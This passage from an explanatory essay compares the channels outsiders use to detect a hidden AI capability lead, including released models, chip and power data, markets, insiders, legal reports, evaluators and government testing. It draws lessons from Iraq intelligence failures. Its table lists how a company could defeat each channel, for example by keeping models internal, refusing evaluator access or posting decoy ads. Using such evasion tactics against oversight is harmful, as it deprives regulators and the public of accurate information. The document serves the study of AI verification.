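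The claim about mobile biological weapons plants came almost entirely from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The National Security Archive, a research institute, says the CIA had received the information only indirectly. The commission also found that frequent reports to the president on the same subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. This is the same mistake as in the earlier example of the analyst and the journalist, but the consequences were far worse.

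People on the ground, not satellite photographs, corrected both errors about Iraq, because they could enter buildings, question scientists and look for the weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons since 1991. Human sources had been valuable after the first war because inspectors could check what defectors said. Without such checks, they were disastrous before the second.

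AI chips resemble Iraq's aluminum tubes more than Soviet launch sites, because the same chips can serve customers or train a secret model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images and public information with inspections of suspect sites. Outsiders should also decide in advance what would count against their suspicions, because if they treat an AI company's boasts, denials and silence as equally good evidence of a secret lead, they will never discover that there isn't one.

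### The channels compared

The main sources of evidence fail in different ways, which makes them more useful together than any one is alone:

| Channel | What it shows | Delay | Likely error | Who can see it | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | The least a company can do | 1–4 months for most of 2026 | Misses the whole hidden lead | Everyone | Keep the best model internal |
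| Chips, buildings and electricity | Total computing power | Months of warning for new sites, but about 8 months' delay for use by each developer | Factor of 1.4 for a site's power, about 4.8 for effective compute | Anyone with satellite images and records | Use small or rented sites, or hide a model inside a known one |
| Markets and filings | Spending, risks and investors' expectations | Instant for prices, up to several months for accounts | Prices also reflect unrelated news | Everyone | Stay private, or omit facts that aren't material |
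| Insiders and hiring | Secret models, plans and new kinds of work | Unpredictable | Exaggeration and partial knowledge | Journalists and officials first | Tell fewer people, or post decoy advertisements |
| Legal reports | Risks from internal use | Usually up to 3 months | Depends on what the company omits | Mostly officials | Write vague summaries |
| Independent evaluators | Test results and internal records | About 9 weeks for METR's four-company report | Speed-up estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times | Evaluators, and the public in part | Refuse access or hide a model |
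| Government testing | Mainly cyber capability | Before release, if the company takes part | Unknown to the public | Agencies and the company | Decline the voluntary review |

The seven channels are not all independent. The best estimate of the chips at Colossus 2 comes partly from SpaceX's own filing, and journalists often get spending figures from insiders. Before combining two channels, outsiders need to check whether both rely on the same company statement.

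An evaluator with access to every leading company's internal models could calculate concentration much more accurately by giving them all the same tests. METR had that kind of access to four companies in early 2026 but tried not to invite comparisons. It could instead publish a single concentration score, with its unit and likely error, without naming the leader or releasing any company's results. The public would then have a better idea of whether one company dominated, although a dominant company could probably tell from the score that it was the leader.
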